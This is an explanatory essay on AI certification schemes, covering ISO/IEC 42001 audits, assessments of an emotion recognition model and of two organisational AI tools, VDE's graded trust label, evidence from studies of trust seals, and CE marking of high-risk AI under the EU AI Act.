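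The argument for auditing the company is that an audit can find things that a test of its software would miss. If a hospital reports on a Saturday that the latest version is missing bleeds, an accuracy test can't show whether anyone at the company will read the report, have the authority to withdraw the version and warn the other hospitals. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system. Good incident handling also carries over to the next version of the software, whereas a test result may not.

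This is a good argument for certifying organisations as well as products, but not instead of them. ISO/IEC seem to agree, since they allow a management-system certificate to be used in a separate product certification scheme, which has its own standards, so that assessors do not repeat work. For high-risk AI, European standards bodies have drafted their own quality-management standard, tied to the EU's AI Act.

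It is harder to establish whether certified companies build better AI, because they mostly publish only the outcome of the audit. Gauthier and Leist report that IBM completed the process in under three months with zero nonconformities, and AWS reported no findings at its first surveillance audit. Either result could reflect excellent management or an undemanding audit.

The favourable studies of ISO 14001 mentioned earlier are somewhat encouraging, but the certified companies may already have been better run, and the same could be true in AI. IBM presents its certificate as confirming years of investment in AI safety and governance, so it might well have done better than a careless competitor even without the certificate. A fairer test would compare the incident records of the same companies before and after certification with those of similar companies that had not yet applied. That would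 take several years of data, and the certificate of AWS, an early holder, is not due for renewal until late 2027.

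## Two attempts to assess an AI system against a framework

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI work and may never test a model. To assess a particular system, someone has to decide what it should do, measure what it does and judge whether that is good enough. Two research teams published attempts at this in 2026. A team in Graz, Austria, assessed a model it had built, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States assessed systems belonging to two other organisations.

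### The steps of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The Graz team used the AI Assessment Catalog of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, address it to developers as well as outside assessors. Its six dimensions are reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control, which concerns how people and the system share tasks and decisions. The assessment runs as follows:

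1. Describe the system and mark where it ends and the surrounding equipment begins.
2. Rate each dimension low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause, and drop those rated low. Reliability can never be low, because a system whose errors do no harm might as well produce random answers.
3. For each remaining dimension, identify the risks and set objectives.
4. Turn the objectives into criteria, with a target range for anything measurable.
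5. Document the measures and tests that show whether the system meets the criteria.
6. Judge whether the risks left in each dimension are negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.
7. Weigh the dimensions against each other, since a gain in one can cost something in another. Greater transparency, for example, can help attackers.

At the fifth step, an assessor can rely on the developer's test reports or run new tests. New tests raise the assurance level, which is the degree of confidence the assessment supports.

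The catalogue contains no minimum scores, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For machine translation, for example, Poretschkin and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rates a translation against a human one. Developers therefore propose their own targets, much as companies set their own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike those companies, developers must justify each target in detail for the application, and an assessor can find the justification inadequate.

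### Fairness in an emotion recognition model

The Graz researchers chose *RIOT*, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues accordingly.

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) first worked as outsiders, from public documents. They had to assume which model the installation used, because nobody had disclosed it. They rated transparency and safety low and the other four dimensions medium, then examined two of those four, reliability and fairness. They thought the system could pass on reliability after better testing and documentation. It failed on fairness because its developers had defined neither the groups to compare nor a way to compare them. The catalogue was thorough but slow to use,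 with near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. It also relied so heavily on documents that an assessor never had to look at the code.

The development team was no longer available to fix the faults, so in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model, improved it and assessed it again. The table shows fairness at each main step.

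| Step | What the catalogue requires | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify groups that the system may disadvantage | Sorted faces by gender, three racial categories and five age groups |
| Criterion | Choose a fairness metric and a target range, and justify both | Compared accuracy between groups, but stated no maximum gap |
| Measurement | Test on data that the model has not seen | Found gaps of 3.56 percentage points between women and men and 7.85 between racial groups. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, and above 68% for younger people |
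| Verdict | Say whether the system meets the criteria and record any shortfall | Called the gaps acceptable, noted the oldest group as a known limitation and passed the system |

The weak point is the criterion, which states no maximum, so a reader cannot tell why 7.85 points is acceptable or whether 12 would have been. The choice of metric also matters, and the catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness. If the model tended to mistake calm men for angry and calm women for frightened, its accuracy could be the same for both groups, but the film would treat them differently.

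The result for older people is harder to accept. Accuracy for this group was 45.61%, more than 14 points below the 60% minimum the researchers had set for overall accuracy. They said that they could not find more training images of people over 70, that older people were not the installation's main audience, and that anyone using the model elsewhere would have to solve the problem before certification. This argument is reasonable for an art installation, but the researchers made it after measuring accuracy. The group was probably small, since 26 correct answers out of 57 would give 45.61%. The researchers also generated the demographic labels with another program, FairFace, whose mistakes could hide a real difference in accuracy between groups or create a false one.

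### What testing added to the documents

On reliability, the researchers found a fault that they had missed when they worked from documents. The rebuilt original was right 53.88% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing among four emotions, but it gave the four emotions almost equal probabilities. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split would give 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to each emotion, and its maximum for four emotions is ln 4, or about 1.386.

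The improved version reached 68.19% accuracy, 78.7% confidence and an entropy of 0.53. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as a gain in reliability. But if 78.7% is the average over all test images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points. The catalogue lists unrealistic estimates of uncertainty as a separate risk, so an outside assessor might have challenged this part of the verdict.

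The reported gain in accuracy is also less certain than it appears. The researchers measured the old model on validation data and the new one on test data, after adding a third collection of images and halving the number of calm faces. Their rebuilt baseline had about 1,700 adjustable parameters, whereas their 2025 paper lists 15,640 for the original, so the baseline may not closely match the model that visitors encountered.

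The assessment was also incomplete because the researchers lacked time to cover autonomy and data protection, which carried medium risk as well. They therefore could not weigh all the relevant dimensions against each other. They do not claim that their verdict shows conformity with the EU's AI Act, which classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it is permitted. Following the harmonised standards would give a presumption of conformity, but those standards were unfinished, and the catalogue is not one of them. The catalogue also cannot replace the legal procedure, which further requires a quality management system and monitoring after the system goes into use.

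### An assessment from outside

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for assessors from outside the team that builds and runs a system. The assessor finds the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. Interviews cover every stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. For instance, leaders have to say which alternatives without AI they considered, and deployers have to say how they would know when to withdraw the model.

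The assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documentation. The assessor rates each topic twice, once for the process the organisation followed and once for the outcome, using a scoring grid called a maturity matrix. The grid has four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The whole system then receives one of four grades, one of which means the assessor did not get enough access to evaluate it.

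The researchers tried this on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

The tagging tool had problems before anyone trained a model. A leader said the project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The project team had not adequately consulted the people whose daily work the tool was supposed to help. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted concrete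 information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. The agency had also gone through three development teams, and the turnover had left gaps in what anyone could tell the assessors.

Kim and colleagues tried out the interviews in both pilots but did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that assessors should examine alongside them. On their own scale, a real assessment with this access would presumably have received the grade for inadequate access. They also did not interview anyone seeking housing, and one end-user doubted that such people would understand the questions.

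The team also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, after showing them the framework for ten minutes. Most thought it comprehensive and usable by professionals. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three warned that assessors could make errors, for instance by judging inconsistently. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and none of the six had used the framework. A centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the work. The interviews suggest that professionals find the framework plausible, but they do not show that it produces correct verdicts.

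### What each team could see

The Graz researchers had the training images, could run the model on faces sorted by age, and could retrain it when a result was poor. Interviews would probably not have revealed that the model rated all four emotions almost equally.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers asked whether anyone needed the tagging tool, which might have passed every accuracy test and still been useless to the people it was for. The Fraunhofer catalogue includes a question about the problem an application solves, but Autischer and colleagues took the film's purpose as given and do not report asking any visitors about it. An outsider might have asked Palmer why the film needed emotion recognition when viewers could press a button, or what happens to someone whose face the model misreads.

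Both teams relied on judgement to turn evidence into a verdict. The Graz researchers used it when they decided that a gap was acceptable. The maturity matrix requires it because of how its levels are worded. On fit with the organisation, a system that aligns with "some" existing best practices is basic and one that aligns with "most" is intermediate, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the housing tool and still choose different levels.

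### Tying each requirement to a test

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, describes a Swiss scheme that reduces this freedom. They worked with the certification company CertX and drew on 38 standards, laws and guidelines. The scheme breaks each aspect of trustworthiness into objectives, refines these with criteria and metrics, and attaches "means of compliance", which may be processes, documents or technical tests. The version in the paper has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance.

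One objective is for the applicant to define metrics for performance and reliability. To meet it, the applicant chooses metrics for each main task, justifies the choice, and states the performance expected on training, validation and test data. Neither the scheme nor the Fraunhofer catalogue sets the threshold, but the scheme requires the applicant to record a figure. If the Graz team had done this for fairness, it would have had to state a maximum gap.

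The scheme also makes evidence traceable. A project-management program links each means of compliance to its objective and keeps a history of changes. Other software records versions of the code, the data and the model's settings, and the tests run again whenever the code or data changes. An assessor can then see which version produced a result. The researchers tried their methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on building sites, but they report no verdict on either. They have postponed work on fairness, partly because no metric for it is universally accepted.

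### Would a second assessor agree?

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a test in which two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3, using the same rules and the same frozen evidence. They gave identical scores for 60% of the controls and scores within one level of each other for 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily larger disagreements count. This is respectable agreement for a graded scale, but the remaining disagreement is more of a concern for a certificate, because a one-level difference can decide the outcome if the pass mark falls between the two scores.

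The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a control but the files contained nothing to inspect. For example, the documentation might mention scans for vulnerabilities while nothing in the software's release process enforced them. One assessor could give credit for the intention while the other looked for proof. The Fraunhofer catalogue and the interviews at Carnegie Mellon depend heavily on such descriptions, so their assessors might well disagree at least as often.

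Measurements can also vary when nobody changes the model. Computers can store a model's numbers with more or less precision, and rounding may change the result in a borderline case. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), switching to compact 8-bit formats changed five fairness verdicts on models that work with tables of data. In three of the five, a different result for one person would have been enough to change the verdict. The paper recommends that auditors declare the numerical settings, groups, tests and claim before scoring, then score the frozen model twice under each setting. This matters more when groups are small. If the emotion model's oldest group did contain 57 images, one image would move its accuracy by almost two percentage points.

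*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors of leading AI companies define in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, ideally register their test plans, and check that the system they evaluate is the one in use. The Graz team could not meet the last condition because it tested its own reconstruction. The Carnegie Mellon team did not fix its criteria in advance. It used its first interviews to help design the matrix, applied the matrix to the same system, and then revised its questions. This is a normal way to develop a prototype, but it makes the pilots weak evidence that the finished framework works.

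Fixed criteria can also make an assessor miss things. *Frontier AI Auditing* lets auditors widen an inquiry as it proceeds, and Kim and colleagues found that they had to adapt their questions to each person. An assessor can make such changes and still keep a fixed pass mark, provided they record what changed and why. If they discover halfway through that nobody wanted the tagging tool, they should report it. But they should not lower the required accuracy after seeing the score, because the standard would then depend on the result.

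The Graz team has published its code and improved model, so a second assessor could probably reproduce the 45.61%. But that assessor could honestly reach the opposite verdict from the same figures, because the team did not set a minimum score for each age group or limit the intended audience beforehand. If it had required at least 60% for every age group, anyone repeating the test would have had to fail the model. They could have passed it for a narrower use if the team had excluded people over 70 from the intended audience at the outset.

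## Germany's graded AI trust label and the evidence on how people read labels

The Graz team passed its emotion model without setting a limit on the gaps between groups. The issuer of a label can instead publish grades and let buyers set the limit. VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, took this approach in its specification VDE SPEC 90012. VDE (2022) modelled it on the energy labels for household appliances, with a scale from A to G for each of several qualities.

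### From values to observable facts

The method is called VCIO, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Peylo, Slama et al., 2022) divides trustworthiness into five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has criteria that specify what fulfilling it involves. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the product or its maker, and the observables are the possible answers, ranked from A (best) to G (worst). There are 15 criteria and 53 indicators.

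For example, one fairness criterion is that developers attend to fairness while they build the system. One indicator for this criterion is whether they have metrics to track fairness. A single metric earns an E and several earn a D. An A requires several metrics that cover the system's whole life, were worked out with the people affected, and are documented for the public. The measured results do not affect the grade, so the Graz model would get the same grade on this indicator whether its accuracy differed between racial groups by one percentage point or by twenty.

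Most of the other indicators are similar. Even the reliability questions are about whether the developers justified their metrics, tested the system in the right conditions and planned for failures, and none sets a required accuracy.

Bosch, BASF, Siemens, SAP, the testing company TÜV SÜD and several universities took part in the work. VDE allows such a consortium to publish a specification without involving every stakeholder, so this is a weaker kind of document than a full standard. Peylo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can deduce the questions from the values, and that each level requires new value judgements. They do not say who should assign the grades or how long a grade remains valid.

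### Working out a privacy grade

Suppose the maker of the hospital's triage software wants a grade for privacy. Each letter grade has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The findings below are invented, but the questions and grades follow the specification.

| Criterion | Question | Finding | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Does the organisation comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law? | Yes | A | 0 |
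| Data protection | How anonymous is the data? | Codes replace the names | D | 3 |
| Data protection | Can anyone extract personal data from the system? | Only with great effort | C | 2 |
| Data protection | What protects the system against attacks? | Countermeasures and access control, but no trial break-ins | C | 2 |
| Consent and information | Does the consent process include a privacy impact assessment? | Yes, in general terms | C | 2 |
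| Consent and information | Can the people affected see that assessment? | Yes, in general terms | C | 2 |
| Consent and information | Can they review and correct their data? | Yes, on request | B | 1 |
| Consent and information | Has anyone examined the consent process for subtle manipulation? | Yes, but nobody told users what the examination found | E | 4 |

The assessor first averages the scores within each criterion. Data processing has one question and scores 0, an A. Data protection averages 7/3, or 2.33, which rounds to 2, a C. Consent and information averages 9/4, or 2.25, which also rounds to 2, a C. The assessor then averages the three criteria: (0 + 2 + 2)/3 is 1.33, which rounds to 1, so the software gets a B for privacy.

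That B depends heavily on the rounding. Peylo and colleagues call for a "rounded average" but also tell the assessor to round "to the next integer", which could mean rounding up. Their worked example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings. The same eight answers give different grades under different rules:

| Rule | Calculation | Privacy grade |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number at each stage | (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 | B |
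| Round up at each stage | (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2 | C |
| Round only at the end | (0 + 2.33 + 2.25)/3 = 1.53 | C |
| Average all eight answers equally | 16/8 = 2 | C |
| Let the worst answer decide | 4 | E |

Averaging by criterion also gives the questions unequal weights. The single question on the GDPR counts for a third of the privacy grade, while the question on anonymity counts for a ninth.

The specification has two exceptions to averaging within a criterion. An A on an indicator marked as a "positive anchor" gives the whole criterion an A. Anonymity is one, so data protection gets an A if the data set contains no personal data, even if the maker has done nothing to prevent attacks. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the whole criterion a G, but the tables mark no indicator as a negative anchor. Neither kind of anchor applies when the criteria are combined into a value.

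Averaging the criteria can produce odd results. A company that does not comply with the GDPR gets a G for data processing, but if it earned an A on the other two privacy criteria, its average would be (6 + 0 + 0)/3, or 2, and its product would get a C for privacy. Two of the three fairness criteria concern working conditions in the supply chain and the environment, so a developer that had done nothing about discrimination could also get a C for fairness by looking after its suppliers' workers, running its data centres on renewable energy and recycling its electronic waste.

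The specification is stricter about components. If a product uses several data sets of different quality, the worst one determines the answer to each question. A similar rule for the most serious questions, such as compliance with the law, would prevent the results above.

### Why the label has no pass mark

Peylo and colleagues made the grades independent of how much harm a product could do. They set no minimum grade, but a buyer or a government can set one. In a slide presentation, Sebastian Hallensleben (2023), who led the project at VDE, gave "Privacy A, Transparency D" as an example of what a label might show. Hallensleben contrasted such descriptions with fixed moral rules about whose life matters more.

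Grades suit buyers with different needs. A hospital might insist on a B for privacy and reliability, while a factory that uses AI to sort screws could accept an F for privacy because the system handles no personal data. Grades also give the maker of a C product a reason to improve it, which a pass-fail certificate doesn't do once the product has passed. By using grades, VDE also avoided the argument over thresholds that CEPEJ never settled.

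The drawback is that no product can fail. The buyer has to decide whether a D for transparency is good enough for triage software, and a small hospital may have nobody who can. It may take the label itself as a sign of approval, particularly if the vendor's brochure shows VDE's name in larger type than the grades.

The comparison with energy labels also has limits. A refrigerator's grade is based on measured electricity use, while most of VDE's grades depend on what the developer did and wrote down. EU law requires manufacturers to display a refrigerator's energy grade even when it is poor, but the maker of an AI product with poor grades can leave the label off.

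### The IEEE mark and how many systems carry either

The engineering association IEEE runs a scheme closer to an ordinary certificate. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, assesses products on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The assessment can cover all four areas or only those relevant to the product, according to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. The applicant and an authorised assessor agree on the scope, identify which ethical risks and criteria apply, and collect the evidence. An independent certifier then reviews the case and decides whether to grant the mark.

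A product either gets the IEEE CertifAIEd mark or does not, which is simpler for a buyer than five letter grades. But two marked products may have been assessed against different criteria, so a hospital concerned about bias would need to check that the assessment covered it.

IEEE SA also sells a lighter review, in which one licensed assessor examines the product. The company pays 499 dollars a year to appear in a register and can use the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. A buyer could easily miss the difference between "assessed with" and "certified".

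Both schemes are still on offer, but few products are known to have used them. The City of Vienna earned the IEEE mark in 2021, and TÜV SÜD later issued its first certificate under the scheme to Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up. IEEE SA has a register of certified products but does not promote a total. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 300 assessors in July 2026, far more than the number of announced certificates. VDE was still offering its specification that month, but there appears to be no public count of products with its A-to-G label.

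The German method has had more influence on later schemes. In November 2025 a national project called MISSION KI launched a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal for AI that falls below the EU's high-risk threshold. VDE worked on it with partners including PwC Germany and Fraunhofer IAIS, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists VDE SPEC 90012 as one of the main sources for the standard's test criteria. The new standard always requires an assessment of reliability but allows other values to be left out under defined conditions. A 2024 specification that IEEE SA presented as the foundation for an AI trust label also uses grades, in its case for six principles.

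German buyers may soon have too many AI labels to tell apart. In July 2025 TÜV SÜD announced its own mark for low-risk AI, starting with driverless warehouse vehicles and software that controls automatic sliding doors. TÜV SÜD had already helped write VDE's specification, and it also certifies products for IEEE.

### What experiments on AI labels have measured

In *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, IEEE SA promises companies that certification builds consumer trust and "directly drives adoption", but cites no trial. Even if the promise is true, a label might not help the people who read it, because they might come to trust a bad product.

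Suppose one program gives correct advice 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. Users cannot tell which advice is wrong, and they follow half of what each program gives them. Both programs then receive the same label. Users trust both more and start to follow 70% of the advice from each. For every 100 pieces of advice from the worse program, they now follow 28 wrong ones instead of 20. A useful label would have made them rely more on the better program and less on the worse one.

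*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, an early study of AI labels published in 2023 by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people chosen to match the census. A label significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the model worked, which is reasonable for a label that mostly covers data handling. But survey participants judged descriptions of situations, so the survey could not show whether the label led them to a better product.

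In a later experiment, published in 2024 as *In Seal We Trust?*, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the body behind the seal. If so, a seal's effect may depend on whether people know and trust the certifier, regardless of the quality of its work.

Neither study shows how people respond to a bad grade. Pfeuffer (2025) designed an experiment to test this. Participants rated how much they trusted a hypothetical smart fridge and a hypothetical voice assistant, and how anxious each made them. They then saw labels indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, some graphic and some text, and rated the products again. They also put a monetary value on the labelled products. This design can separate the effect of having a label from the effect of the grade on it, which matters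 for a scheme like VDE's. Because the products are hypothetical, it cannot show whether people's trust matches a product's real quality.

Interviews can reveal misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss. In a study described in the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, researchers showed a prototype label to 16 developers, users and interested laypeople and asked them what it would be useful for. A sample of 16 is too small for estimating how common any reaction is.

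Reviews of the schemes do not fill this gap. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), which the EU-funded project reissued in 2025, compares labels and certificates already in use across several industries and examines how much of the AI Act and other regulations each one covers. This is useful to a company choosing a scheme, but a label that covers every article of the law could still mislead its readers.

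A better experiment would give people working programs of known accuracy, label some correctly and others incorrectly, and count how often people follow the programs' right and wrong advice. Without such results, the best evidence on whether a voluntary label leads people to better products comes from older labels on websites.

### Privacy seals that pointed to worse websites

From the late 1990s, the American organisation TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they met its privacy requirements. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether websites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. He reported that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

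SiteAdvisor's tests did not cover everything in a privacy policy, so a site could fail them and still have met TRUSTe's requirements. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have done better to choose sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it did not come only from comparing shops with hobby pages.

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every company each year, but in November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The Commission also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. The skipped checks meant that a site could get worse and keep its seal, but they do not explain Edelman's result, since his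 data came from the start of that period.

Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mostly the wrong people. A famous online shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that gives away screensavers bundled with advertising software has much more to gain. If both pay a similar fee and the certifier hardly checks what they say, the unknown site is more likely to apply and will probably pass.

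A simple formula shows when this makes a seal misleading. The odds that a site with the seal is bad are

odds among all sites × (*a*<sub>bad</sub> / *a*<sub>good</sub>) × (*p*<sub>bad</sub> / *p*<sub>good</sub>),

where *a* is the share of sites of each kind that apply and *p* is the share of those applicants that pass. If bad sites are three times as likely to apply, the seal is a good sign only if they are less than a third as likely to pass.

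In Edelman's figures, the odds that a site was untrustworthy were 5.4 to 94.6 with TRUSTe's seal and 2.5 to 97.5 without it, so they were about 2.2 times as high with the seal. TRUSTe would have had to reject about 55% of the untrustworthy sites it certified, without losing any good ones, just to make its seal no worse than having no seal, and more than that to make it a useful guide.

### How a voluntary label can avoid this

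The certifier controls the second ratio. It can set requirements that a bad applicant would struggle to meet, gather its own evidence and check again after granting the label. Edelman found that BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign. This is only one comparison between two American schemes, but it is consistent with the mechanism.

VDE's specification is vulnerable here because so many of its questions are about documents. A careless developer can write a data sheet or publish a fairness definition almost as easily as a careful one, especially now that AI can draft both. Requiring an assessor to run the system would help, because it is harder to get a bad product through an accuracy test than to fill in a form. IEEE's independent certifier offers some protection if it turns applicants away. Publishing the number of refusals would let buyers judge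 how often it does.

The first ratio depends on who applies. Good companies have more reason to seek a label if buyers ask for it, and grades can help if buyers treat a missing label as a bad sign. If every hospital assumed that triage software without a privacy grade deserved a G, a maker with an F would gain by showing it, as would makers with better grades, and only the worst products would have no label. This works only if hospitals know the label and believe its grades, and few can know a scheme with so few announced users.

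A hospital can already make the label compulsory for its own purchases, as the energy label is for refrigerators. It can require every bidder to submit the same set of grades, with the evidence for each, and reject any bid that leaves one out. A vendor then cannot hide a poor grade and remain eligible.

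## CE marking of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an assessment compulsory for uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk, whoever buys the system, whereas a buyer can demand a label only for its own purchases. The Act follows the method that EU law already applies to toys, lifts and medical devices. Since 1985, EU legislators have usually written only the "essential requirements" for a product into law and left the technical detail to European standards. The manufacturer shows that the product meets the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on it.

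The mark means much the same for AI. The Act's current wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines CE marking as a marking a provider uses to indicate that a system conforms to the requirements. The definition does not mention an outside assessor, and most stand-alone high-risk systems will not have one.

These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

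### Screening software, from classification to CE mark

For example, a company selling software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs must follow the steps in the 2024 Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and some of the details.

The company first classifies its own software. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including the analysis of job applications and the evaluation of candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. An exception covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as a program that only converts CVs to a common format. It never covers profiling, which means evaluating people by automated processing of their personal data. The warehouse software profiles applicants when it ranks them, so it is high-risk.

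The company then has to manage the risks for as long as the software is in use. It identifies how the software could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights when recruiters use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, for instance by opening only the ten top-ranked CVs. The company reduces these risks and judges whether those that remain are acceptable. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Graz team set no such threshold for fairness, but the Act gives no figure either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company has to define.

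Other requirements concern the training data, logs and human oversight. If the software was trained on the decisions of warehouses that mostly hired men, it may rank women lower. The company must check its data for such biases and take steps to correct them. It must also design the software so that a recruiter can understand its results and override them.

The company records all this in its technical documentation, which covers the system's purpose, design, data, tests and risk management. It must finish this file before it sells the software and keep it for the authorities for ten years. The amendment simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The employer who buys the software receives separate instructions for use, which must state how accurate the software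 is.

Next comes the conformity assessment. For recruitment software the procedure is "internal control", and the company carries out three checks itself:

1. Its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

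If the company is satisfied that its software complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that compliance. It also registers the software in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which can be digital.

An employer can tell from the CE marking whether an outside body took part in the assessment. If a notified body carried it out, that body's identification number follows the letters CE, but the warehouse software will have only the letters.

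### Who carries out the assessment

The table shows the routes. "Section A" and "Section B" are the two parts of Annex I, the Act's list of EU product laws.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
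| Biometric systems in Annex III, if those standards and specifications do not exist or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, which checks the AI requirements as part of the product's existing procedure |
| AI in products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft | Whoever the product's own law names, under that law's requirements |

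The biometric group covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. The standards for these systems are mostly unfinished, so if the rules applied today, a company selling a model like the one in the Graz team's *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* could not assess it without a notified body. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

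A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It has access to the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product, and it audits the quality management system during that time. This is far more scrutiny than the maker of the warehouse software faces, though a notified body's approval did not prevent the French breast-implant fraud.

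Hospital triage software is a medical device, so it goes to a notified body that already assesses such devices. The 2026 amendment may shorten this work by letting the Commission limit AI Act requirements when medical device law already contains equivalent ones, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. The amendment goes further for machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B, so a factory robot with AI will follow machinery law, and very little of the AI Act will apply to it directly.

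The 2024 Act lets companies assess recruitment software themselves. According to its recitals, professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the risks of stand-alone AI are different, so outside assessment should be limited at first. This is reasonable, since an engineer who knows how a lift fails may not know how a ranking program discriminates. The Commission may later extend the notified-body route to recruitment and other listed uses if there are enough competent bodies.

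There may not be enough notified bodies even for biometrics. Each member state appoints an authority that assesses, designates and monitors these bodies, but it is unclear how many have been designated under the AI Act. The European Union cited delays in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Self-assessment has some value because a false declaration is risky. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and take a system off the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. But these authorities mostly act after a system is on sale, and they need someone to give them a reason to investigate. Faults in an AI system can be harder for the people affected to notice than a broken toy.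 A rejected applicant, for example, rarely learns how the software ranked the others.

### What a harmonised standard is worth to the provider

The maker of the warehouse software could satisfy the requirement on bias in many ways, and an authority might reject the one the maker chose. A harmonised standard removes much of this uncertainty. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described how such a standard is made. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to develop it. A committee of experts writes a draft, anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote. The Commission then reviews the result and, if it approves, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

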